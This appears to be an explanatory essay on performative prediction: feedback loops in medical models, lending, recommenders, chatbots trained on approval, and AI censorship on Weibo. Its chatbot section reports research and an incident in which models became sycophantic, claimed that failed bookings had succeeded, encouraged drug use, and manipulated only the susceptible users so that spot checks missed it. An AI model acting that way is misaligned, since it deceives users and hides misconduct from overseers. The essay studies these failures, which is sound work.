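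Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that a learner can always reach approximate stability, however people react, by using a *no-regret* algorithm. Over many rounds, the average loss of such an algorithm becomes as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The learner then draws at random from all the models the algorithm produced.

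In the army example, the office could toss a coin each day to choose between forecasting 50% and slightly less. On about half the days everybody would complain, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better over the whole record. For the more frightened citizens, the office would only need to forecast the average of all past months instead of copying the latest. The forecasts would then run 0.5, 0.25, 0.233, 0.230 and approach 0.227.

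This is a considerable advance, because earlier theory required people to react only weakly and smoothly. It also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that when the ratio exceeds one, finding a single stable model can be as hard as any problem in a class that has no known fast general method. But a stable mixture has the same limitation as a stable model, because it fits only the complaints people make under threat, not what they would have said otherwise.

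An optimal forecast is harder to find than a stable one. The office can check whether a forecast is stable just by comparing it with the complaints that follow. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would have performed on the data that model would have produced. I computed the optimum of 38.9% from a formula for the citizens' reaction, but a real government would have to discover that formula by varying the policing.

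Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima lie close together when people react weakly and the loss is strongly convex. Their upper limit on the distance can be much larger than the true distance. For the complaint forecast, the limit is 40 points and the true distance is 3.

### Accurate medical models that harm patients

Hospitals often judge a model that predicts patients' outcomes by its *discrimination*, which is how well it ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model predicts higher survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the AUC can rise because the model is harming people.

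In their hypothetical case, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and continues radiotherapy only for patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

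Suppose a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When the centre treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. After adopting the model, the centre stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours. Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

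Conversely, a useful model can look less accurate because people act on its predictions. Suppose that, without treatment, 10 of 100 low-risk patients and 30 of 100 high-risk patients would have a heart attack, and that doctors use a model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk. Fifteen people avoid a heart attack, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If a hospital stopped using the model because of this drop, it would no longer prevent those heart attacks.

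Hospitals can also check a model's *calibration*, meaning whether 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The model at the cancer centre would fail this check, since it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the model in the heart drug case would fail too, so the check can't distinguish harm from benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect.

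If the centre retrains after the first alarm, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The centre will leave these patients untreated because of that prediction, which will be correct as long as they go untreated. The centre will then have reached a stable point at which the model is calibrated and ranks patients better than before, but its use leads to 20 additional deaths per 200 patients.

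The proofs cover a simple case in which one yes-or-no characteristic decides treatment and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In the researchers' numerical experiments, the AUC of some harmful models rose at ordinary sizes of treatment effect, sometimes by more than 0.1. They do not estimate how many models in use are like this. They are concerned that American and European regulators recommend monitoring models after deployment but focus on predictive performance. They would rather have hospitals choose at random which doctors can use the model, then compare the outcomes of those doctors' patients with those of other doctors' patients.

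Such a model can also keep doctors from noticing that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If ECMO improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that learning suffers even when a prediction changes only how the outcome comes about, as when life support is withdrawn from a comatose patient who would have died anyway.

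### Changing a population and learning about it

The results so far apply when a model's user sees everyone who reacts. Usually the user sees only a sample and needs to know whether a model that works there will work elsewhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this question when the people in the sample, the people outside it, or both react to the predictions.

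One example is an employment agency that predicts who will remain out of work for a long time and offers those people training. The training is meant to get them into jobs, so the agency wants its predictions to turn out wrong. It tries the model in Bavaria, retrains it on data from people there who have already been through the programme, and then has to decide whether to trust it in the rest of Germany.

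If n people are in the sample and at most m of them change in each round because of the predictions, then the *response rate* is m/n. Rodemann and colleagues prove, among other results, a limit on how much worse the model can do in the original population than in its latest training sample. Leaving out the constants, the limit has two parts:

- a sampling part, which shrinks towards zero as n grows; and
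- a reaction part, which grows with m/n and does not shrink as n grows if the response rate stays the same.

A bigger sample can't make up for a strong reaction to the predictions. Retraining on the same people can make things worse, because each new version of the model changes them again. If the model and the data each change a lot in response to the other, the part of the error caused by people's reactions grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds.

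Rodemann and colleagues call the worst case behind these limits an "empirical echo chamber". Suppose a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco, who trust it and behave as it predicts. The model then appears to improve each time the company retrains it. When the company releases it across the whole Bay Area, the other drivers do the opposite of what it predicts, which the company could not have foreseen from the San Francisco records.

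To illustrate the size of the limits, the researchers used German administrative records covering 1975 to 2017. They selected 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. The researchers measured error by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With 95% confidence, the model's loss in the population would exceed its loss in the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling contributed about 0.01 of that limit and reaction 0.29.

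A log loss of 0.3 is large, nearly half the 0.69 that someone would score by giving a 50% chance to every yes-or-no question. The agency would be allowing for that much error although only 3% of the sample had changed. The records also don't contain past predictions, so nobody can tell how many of the 1,816 people changed because of a prediction. Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not as a finding about the agency.

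They then simulated a training programme for 41,585 people who had lost their jobs in 2012. They assigned training to those with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed, varying the share from 1% to 50%, and assumed that everyone trained found work. The more people the agency helped, the weaker the guarantee became for its model in the rest of Germany.

Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Their proof is slightly narrower. It shows that the upper limit on error rises, which does not mean that the error itself does. If training got everyone in Germany a job, it would be very easy to predict who would be employed. In the complaint forecast, too, a stronger intervention made outcomes easier to predict. The limits rise because they allow for any reaction of a given size, including the most misleading one. An agency that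 understood how people respond could often guarantee a lower limit.

Data from people who have reacted are still useful. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the first model, trained before anybody reacted, and treating the later samples as evidence of how many people outside the sample will react. Similar advice could help the complaint office. Its forecast after the month without extra police was 50%, the true level of grievance. The office could learn how strongly citizens react from the next month, when policing reduced complaints to 30%. But once the forecast has settled at 35.7%, every month repeats the same level of policing and the same number of complaints, so an office that kept only its recent records could not work out how many citizens would complain without the extra police.

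### When the rejected cases are missing too

Research on performative prediction usually assumes that the learner sees the outcomes of everyone who reacted. With selective labels, it sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, by Giovani Valdrighi, Isabel Valera and Marcos Medeiros Raimundo, combines the two problems and shows that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far as possible from the right one, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

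Their proof needs only two kinds of applicant. Suppose there are 100 applicants, all of whom would repay. Ten have the feature x = 1 and 90 have x = −1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum. It gives each applicant the score θx, converts the score into a predicted chance of repayment, and accepts everyone whose score is at least zero. If θ is 0, the model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. If θ is 3, it predicts 95% for the ten and 5% for the 90.

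If every applicant's outcome were on record, retraining would choose θ = 0. The model can't give the 90 a better prediction than the ten, and the 90 so outnumber the ten that treating everyone alike minimizes the loss. But if θ starts anywhere above zero, the lender accepts only the ten. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 3, the lender measures a log loss of 0.05 among its borrowers and concludes that the model is excellent. Across all 100 applicants, the loss is 2.75, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0.

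The example is deliberately extreme. Its model can't represent the fact that everybody repays, though a more flexible model might. The example shows that no general guarantee is possible for retraining on accepted cases, but it doesn't establish how large the error would be for an ordinary lender.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining that also uses the features of rejected applicants. The lender uses recorded outcomes for accepted applicants and sets a range of plausible repayment chances for each rejected one. It then looks for the model with the best worst-case performance across those ranges.

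Suppose that a rejected applicant has a chance of repayment somewhere between 70% and 90%, and that the lender is considering a model that predicts 60%. The expected log loss is 0.63 if the truth is 70% and 0.55 if it is 90%, so the method counts the larger figure. The worst case always lies at one end of the range, because the expected loss changes in a straight line as the chance of repayment changes. (The actual formula is a smooth curve that lies somewhat above the larger figure, which keeps the loss strongly convex.)

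The limits come from similar applicants whom the lender accepted. Suppose that borrowers with a credit score of 650 repay 80% of the time, and the lender assumes that a one-point difference in score changes the chance of repayment by at most 0.2 percentage points. An applicant with a score of 600 then has a chance between 70% and 90%. For a score of 500, the range is 50% to 100%, so the limits are much looser for people unlike anyone the lender has accepted. If the lender assumes nothing, it can use 0 to 100% for everyone, but then the guarantee is weak.

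The model is guaranteed to end up within a certain distance of the stable point it would have reached with data on all the outcomes, though it may keep moving within that distance and never settle. The distance grows with the share of applicants the lender rejects and with the width of the ranges. It also grows as εβ/γ approaches one, because errors from earlier rounds then take longer to fade. With a ratio of 0.4, the accumulated error is at most about 1.7 times the largest error from a single round.

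Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Applicants' scores rose or fell after each decision, and a penalty discouraged the lender from treating Black and white applicants differently. The ranges for rejected applicants quickly narrowed to an average of about 10 percentage points and then to 8. The method's loss was close to that of retraining with every outcome visible, and it came closer to the stable point than any alternative. Adding accepted cases from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining hardly helped. A standard correction that gives extra weight to unlikely acceptances failed badly because it requires overlap, which a strict cut-off rules out.

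In the main tests, the researchers gave the method a figure for how quickly the chance of repayment could change between similar applicants. A real lender can't learn this from accepted cases alone, so it has to choose a figure and risk being wrong. When the researchers halved the true figure, the model came closer to the stable point, but the ranges were no longer certain to contain the truth. They also estimated the figure by accepting 2,000 simulated applicants at random. The estimate was nearly twice the true value, and the model ended up further from the stable point than before, though still closer than the alternatives. The lender's loss hardly changed. A lender that didn't accept some applicants at random would have to ask an expert how different rejected applicants could be from accepted ones.

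## Do recommenders and chatbots learn what people want or what they were led to want?

A *recommender* chooses which videos, songs, products or posts to show each person, usually from records of what that person and others have clicked. It has the lender's problem, because people can't click on a video that the platform didn't show them. Two other effects can distort its records. An item that gets clicks is usually displayed more prominently, which brings it more clicks. Seeing a lot of something may also change how much a person likes it.

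### What a click log leaves out

Suppose a platform's log shows that a viewer clicked on 80 cooking videos and 20 chess videos last month. Any of these four histories could have produced that log.

| What happened | Cooking and chess videos shown | Cooking's share of his clicks if both had equal display today | The same share before he joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| He always preferred cooking | 500 and 500 | 80% | 80% |
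| The platform showed him more cooking | 800 and 200 | 50% | 50% |
| Other people clicked on cooking, so the platform put it at the top of his page | 500 and 500 | 50% | 50% |
| Months of cooking videos gave him a taste for them | 500 and 500 | 80% | 50% |

If the platform also recorded what it displayed, it could recognise the second history, in which he clicks on a tenth of whatever he sees. In the third, it would know that cooking was always at the top, but if it never put chess there, it couldn't tell whether he clicked on cooking because he preferred it or because of its position. To tell the first history from the last, it would need to know what he liked before he joined. Even if old records showed his interest in cooking growing, they wouldn't show that the platform caused it, because people take up cooking for other reasons.

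It is also hard to tell which clicks a recommender caused. In an example from *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat, but he might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier studies had counted such clicks and credited recommenders with roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity and revenue. The 2015 paper instead looked at products that had a surge of visitors while the products recommended beside them did not, and estimated that at least 75% of the clicks on those recommendations would probably have happened without them.

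### Eight copies of one music market

The best evidence on popularity comes from an experiment that ran the same market several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website called Music Lab where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. The site assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

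The independent group's downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. People were randomly assigned to worlds, so any large difference between the worlds had to come from early choices influencing later ones.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person, with download counts beside them. In the second, it listed them in a single column from most to least downloaded. In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second run, which drew a different audience (74% female, compared with 36% in the first). But the second run had its own independent group with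 the same single-column layout, so the change in audience is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 article for The New York Times Magazine, Watts cited the song "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. The typical participant listened to one song and downloaded nothing, so a song that didn't get that first click had few other chances.

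A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false download counts. The researchers inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people in the inverted markets downloaded fewer songs overall.

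A recommender trained on downloads in the world where "Lockdown" came first would rank it as the best of the 48 songs. Real markets run only once, so the engineers would have no other world for comparison. But Salganik and colleagues did not test whether anyone's taste had changed. People took part only once, and someone who downloads a song because others did may like it no more than before.

### Simulated audiences

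Researchers then began to simulate recommenders that retrain on choices they have influenced. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users, each with a fixed taste. Users chose one item at a time, based on both how much it appealed to them and how high the recommender had ranked it. A user would choose the tenth-ranked item over the top one only if it appealed to them about six times as much.

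The researchers measured how much similar users' choices overlapped and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's taste. When they trained each recommender only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When they retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing, but users got no more benefit from what they chose. The users whose choices became most like those of similar users generally benefited least.

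Since tastes were fixed, the users had not come to want the same things. The recommenders had learned partly from their own rankings. Chaney and colleagues point out that this also makes tests on recorded data unreliable, because an algorithm will score well if it resembles the one that was running when people made the recorded choices. MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose data many researchers use, recommends films by finding patterns in its users' ratings, so its data probably favour methods that do the same. (In a preliminary trial, giving some records more weight than others reduced the overlap and increased the benefit to users.)

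*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes change in response to recommendations. The user has an interest score for each item, where zero means a 50% chance of clicking. Each time the recommender shows an item, the score typically rises a little if the user clicks and falls by the same amount if he doesn't. At a 50% chance of clicking, the rises and falls balance. At 60%, he clicks more often than not, so the score tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. Below 50%, it tends to fall. Early luck is therefore amplified, much as in the urn model of patrols, except that here the user's interest changes as well as the record of it.

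Jiang and colleagues call the loop *degenerate* if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this happens under mild conditions when a recommender shows the same item without end:

- Interest reaches ever greater extremes, though it may come back in between, if there is a level above which it always has some chance of rising further and below which it always has some chance of falling further.
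- It goes to an extreme and stays there if, in addition, each change is limited in size and the average change at high and low levels is outward by at least some fixed amount.

A viewer who tires of cooking videos as he sees more of them does not meet the second condition. The proofs do not settle whether real people resemble this viewer or the simulated user, which is an empirical question.

In this model the recommender affected only how fast a user's interests became extreme. Among recommenders that chose items by the user's current interests, the one that knew those interests exactly narrowed them faster than those that had to learn them from clicks. A recommender that chose at random was the slowest, but it did not prevent the drift. Adding some random choices to an accurate recommender could even speed up the drift by uncovering items that the user would become hooked on. The reliable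 remedy was a supply of new items that grew at least in proportion to time, so that the recommender never had to show any item indefinitely.

### Why changing the viewer can pay

None of these recommenders was trained to change anyone's taste, but a system trained to maximise clicks over a long period can learn to do so because that raises its score. Suppose a viewer clicks on 60% of travel videos and 50% of angry political ones, but each political video he sees raises his chance of clicking on the next by five percentage points, up to 90%. A system that maximises the next click will show him travel videos and collect about 60 clicks from 100 videos. One that maximises total clicks over the 100 will show him political videos. Its expected total will be lower than the first system's for the first four videos, equal after the fifth, and about 88 by the end. This can happen even if the designers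 didn't intend it or know that his taste could change.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system scored on the accuracy of its predictions can similarly raise its score without getting better at prediction, if its users become easier to predict. This can happen because their interests change or because the unpredictable users leave. Engineers often assume that they can avoid this by training a system only on its immediate results. Krueger and colleagues built small tests of this assumption.

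In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varied less in the next round and was easier to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way predicted zero. When the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the models often predicted more than 0.5 instead. Each copy was still trained only on the current round, but copies that had made their own next round easier scored better and were kept.

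They also simulated a news site where showing a type of article increased readers' interest in it and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. When models of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the finding is that the training method increased it. They moved the models between copies of the site so that none could benefit from readers it had changed. This worked in the small tests but failed on the news site.

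Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating how a new recommender would change users' tastes before a platform releases it. They trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had chosen, then used it to simulate how tastes would develop under a new one. In their tests, the network did this almost as well as a method that was given the true rules for how tastes changed. But the approach needs an assumption about how people's tastes lead to their choices, and the records must come from varied enough recommenders.

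To judge the changes, they scored the items a user chose in three ways: by his taste at the time, his original taste, and the taste he would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They used the third to approximate how his taste would change "naturally". They then trained a recommender to do well on all three scores.

| What the recommender maximised | Score by current taste | Score by original taste | Score by taste after random recommendations |
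|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores, long-term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement did best by the usual measure, but judged by his original taste, the user would have got nothing from his new choices. Training on all three scores corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the short-term system. Carroll and colleagues call this "slightly lower engagement", though a company that sells advertising might consider the drop large. Random recommendations are also a doubtful standard for natural change, since in Jiang and colleagues' model they too slowly push interests to extremes.

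This study used only simulated users, and the researchers chose a setting that rewarded changing people's tastes. They say nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

### Evidence from real platforms

Real viewers of partisan videos seem to follow their own preferences more than YouTube's recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used bots that watched the same videos as real people, for half as long. The viewing records came from the ratings company Nielsen. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of partisan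 material. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos.

This is good evidence that recommendations have not been the main reason partisan viewers see partisan videos, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The study can separate the effect of current recommendations from that of viewers' current preferences, but it can't show whether earlier recommendations helped form those preferences. The bots had no preferences that could change, and the viewing histories they copied came from people who may already have used the recommender for years.

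To test whether recommendations change what people want, researchers need to change what real people see. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in 2025, did this on a website that imitated YouTube. After each video, participants chose from four more. Some were offered two from each political side, while others were offered three from the same side as the video they had just watched. The slanted choices had little effect on political attitudes. But people watched at most five videos in a session, so the result can't rule out an effect that takes months.

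An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that such effects may be easy to miss. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users (4,965 of them, according to Nature Asia) to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, according to figures quoted in a Werd I/O blog post. The experiment detected no change in which party they supported.

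Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers attribute this partly to the algorithm having led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following them after it was off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. X's record of whom a user follows therefore reflects the algorithm's influence as well as the user's own choices.

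Researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had earlier switched users to a chronological feed and found little change in their politics. The X experiment suggests that the algorithm may have influenced these users before the switch, and that the influence remained afterward. Many people had taken Meta's result as evidence that the algorithm had no political influence. The X experiment does not prove otherwise, because Meta's platforms have different algorithms and users.

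A shorter experiment found that ranking itself can change political attitudes within days. According to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, researchers reordered the feeds of just over 1,200 people for ten days to show them either more or less hostile political content. This changed their feelings towards the opposing party by an amount that would previously have taken at least three years. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* notes that the researchers used a browser extension and did not need X's cooperation. Because the researchers chose the rankings, the experiment does not show how much X's own algorithm was changing attitudes.

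Adjusting for popularity can bring the original problem back, because a recommender's past choices help determine what becomes popular. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used bots to study TikTok's recommendations and found a skew towards Republican videos. The researchers then estimated what the bots would have seen if TikTok had chosen videos purely by views, likes, shares and similar counts. The skew remained, which counts against a simple popularity explanation. But even a feed that matched those counts exactly could have passed on a skew from TikTok's earlier recommendations.

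Together, the experiments show that a feed can change what people follow and, in some cases, what they think. None compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with one trained for the next click, the comparison that would test Carroll and colleagues' prediction on real people.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots learn from people's approval as well as from text. A company typically collects judgements of which answers people prefer, trains a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A judgement records whether a person liked an answer when reading it, not whether the answer was true or helpful. A chatbot can therefore score well by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

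OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model praised poor ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and agreed with people who were angry or distressed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

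OpenAI released the model after it did well on standard evaluations and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases checked for sycophancy. The trial had the same defect as the thumbs-up data, since both measured whether users liked the answers.

The company's explanation is plausible, but several things changed at once, and the company published no experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had run a more controlled test the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, played by another language model. The chatbots learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage harmful habits,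 such as drug use, in users who responded well to encouragement.

When only 2% of the simulated users were open to this kind of manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy often missed it too. Adding safety training or filtering out bad answers helped in some cases, but in others the chatbots learned subtler manipulation. The study shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often real users would reward it.

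People already like agreement, and that is enough to explain what happened in both cases. Krueger and colleagues warned that a system trained on human feedback could also improve its score by making people easier to please. The GPT-4o update was in use for only a few days, which is too short to show whether people who get used to flattery come to expect more of it.

### What retraining converges to

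Hardt gives a reason to hope that repeated retraining will find what people want even if the system's influence is strong. He assumes that an outcome has two parts, one caused by the model's prediction and one that doesn't depend on the model. He calls the second part a *stable signal*, which for a video platform might be a video's quality.

Suppose that 90% of a video's watch time comes from how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on its predicted watch time, and 10% from its quality. Each retraining then gives

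new prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × old prediction

A good video has a quality of 0.8 and a poor one 0.4, but the platform starts by predicting 0.4 for the good video and 0.8 for the poor one. After one retraining, the predictions are 0.44 and 0.76. After seven, they are about 0.61 and 0.59, so the better video ranks higher. They eventually settle at the stable point, 0.8 and 0.4. Hardt proves that if the platform's influence is so strong that predictions would grow without limit, a large enough penalty on big predictions keeps them under control. The predictions then rank the videos correctly, although their sizes are wrong.

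The proof requires the platform to keep showing every kind of video at least occasionally, and this simple version also requires that being shown increases watch time equally for all of them. Hardt also analyses unequal influence, which can make the ranking wrong. For example, if a documentary's new prediction is 0.2 plus half its old one, and a sensational video's is 0.08 plus nine tenths of its old one, the predictions settle at 0.4 and 0.8. The sensational video then ranks first, although its stable signal of 0.08 is less than half the documentary's 0.2.

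An engineer could detect this from three successive models. If the sensational video's predictions run 0.5, 0.53 and 0.557, the second change is nine tenths of the first, so the platform's influence is 0.9 and the stable signal is the remaining 0.08 (0.53 − 0.9 × 0.5). But the calculation works only if the signal stays the same between retrainings. If watching sensational videos gives people a taste for them, the signal changes, and the calculation mixes the change in taste with the effect of display. If the predictions then settled, they would reflect a taste that the platform had helped to create.

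Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier versions wrote. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, each round removes a tenth of the difference between the model and human writing. After 22 rounds, less than 10% of the difference remains. If the developer adds text in the same proportions but keeps all the old generated text, halving the remaining difference takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the developer has already run. Without fresh human text, the model never gets closer to human writing. These results assume unlimited data, perfect training and human writing that stays the same. If people begin to write like chatbots, fresh human text will carry the models' influence too.

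The theory does not deal with ratings, but it suggests that repeatedly retraining a chatbot on them would converge towards whatever people approve of regardless of the model. If people reliably give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, retraining would push the chatbot towards flattery even if it had never changed what anyone wanted.

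## Can machine learning tell a ruler what silenced citizens think?

People who click on videos or rate a chatbot's answers rarely have reason to fear the company collecting the data, but a government that punishes critics has to learn from people who fear it. Writers on technology and politics disagree about whether machine learning could help such a government find out what these people think but don't say.

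In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argued that artificial intelligence could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. In his account, twentieth-century dictatorships gathered information in one place but couldn't process it, while democracies let many people and firms act on what they knew. Machine learning can process enormous amounts of data centrally and usually improves with more of it, so centralizing information could become an advantage. He gave the example of a government that makes all its citizens hand over their DNA sequences and medical records, which would give it an edge in medical research over countries that respect privacy.

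The example suits his argument because a person's genome stays the same when the police read it, while what that person writes about the police may change.

The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace replied in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that AI would make autocrats' decisions worse. Henry Farrell later repeated their reasons in a blog post, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). The first is that officials manipulate figures that affect their careers, and an algorithm trained on those figures inherits the manipulation. The second is that feedback loops that bias algorithms in democracies would do more damage where few people can safely point out the error. The first reason fits the Chinese agency that left corruption complaints out of its reports. But the essay offered no direct test of its arguments, which Farrell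 calls "plausibility claims".

### An experiment with Weibo posts

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this question. He argues that repressive governments have an *authoritarian data problem* because repression removes the information that a repressive AI system needs from the data used to train it. An earlier draft called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The name comes from the "Dictator's Dilemma", Wintrobe's term for a ruler's uncertainty about his support.

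In an invented example, a censor wants a model that flags criticism of the government. If people felt free to speak, every million posts would include 10,000 critical ones, spread over 100 subjects, or about 100 on each. Fear prevents 99% of these critical posts, leaving about one per subject, which is too few for a model to learn how people complain about, say, a failing bank.

Collecting ten times as many posts would give the censor ten examples per subject, but the 1% who still post criticism are an unrepresentative sample. Many have learned to write in hints and puns, so the model learns mainly to recognise those. When a bank fails and thousands of depositors complain in plain words, the model will have been trained on hardly any posts like theirs.

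In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang studied about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. According to Farrell, Yang used a model from a Chinese social media company to score how politically sensitive each post was, which let him approximate the methods of working censors. Yang reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, with the largest drop during political crises. More data from the censored platform made almost no difference, but the model became significantly more accurate when he added posts that Chinese speakers had written about similar subjects on Twitter, which China blocks but does not censor.

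The last two results suggest that the critical Weibo posts were unrepresentative as well as few. If they had only been scarce, more Weibo data would have supplied more of them and improved the model, but only data from people who wrote under different conditions improved it. The governor in the first section had the same problem when he waited for more complaints.

Purdue University, where Yang teaches, announced in 2025 that the American Journal of Political Science had accepted the paper. It is related to his dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, which the University of California, San Diego, kept under embargo until 19 September 2026. The paper's abstract gives the directions of the effects but not their sizes. It is compatible with past repression causing a censor to miss one more sensitive post in a hundred, which would be a nuisance, or a third of them, which would be a serious weakness.

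The experiment also measures something narrower than a ruler's knowledge of his people, because a sensitivity score reflects what a company thinks the government will not tolerate. A post about a banned film may score higher than one about unpaid wages, even if far more people care about the wages.

Yang also writes in the 2023 abstract that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis. In Kuran's model, some people instead join a movement they privately dislike. A censor wants to delete a hostile post whether or not it is sincere, but a ruler who counted insincere posts would overestimate the opposition.

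### Borrowed data

If foreign posts correct the errors in a censor's model, open societies are helping to train it. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how data from democracies improve AI for repression, while censored and propagandistic text from autocracies affects AI built in democracies.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions how much foreign posts can help, because the coded speech people use on Weibo or the messaging service WeChat may not resemble anything on Twitter. Yang found a clear gain despite such differences. Both can be right if the model learns the plain language of a crisis from Twitter, while the coded language of ordinary times remains hard to interpret.

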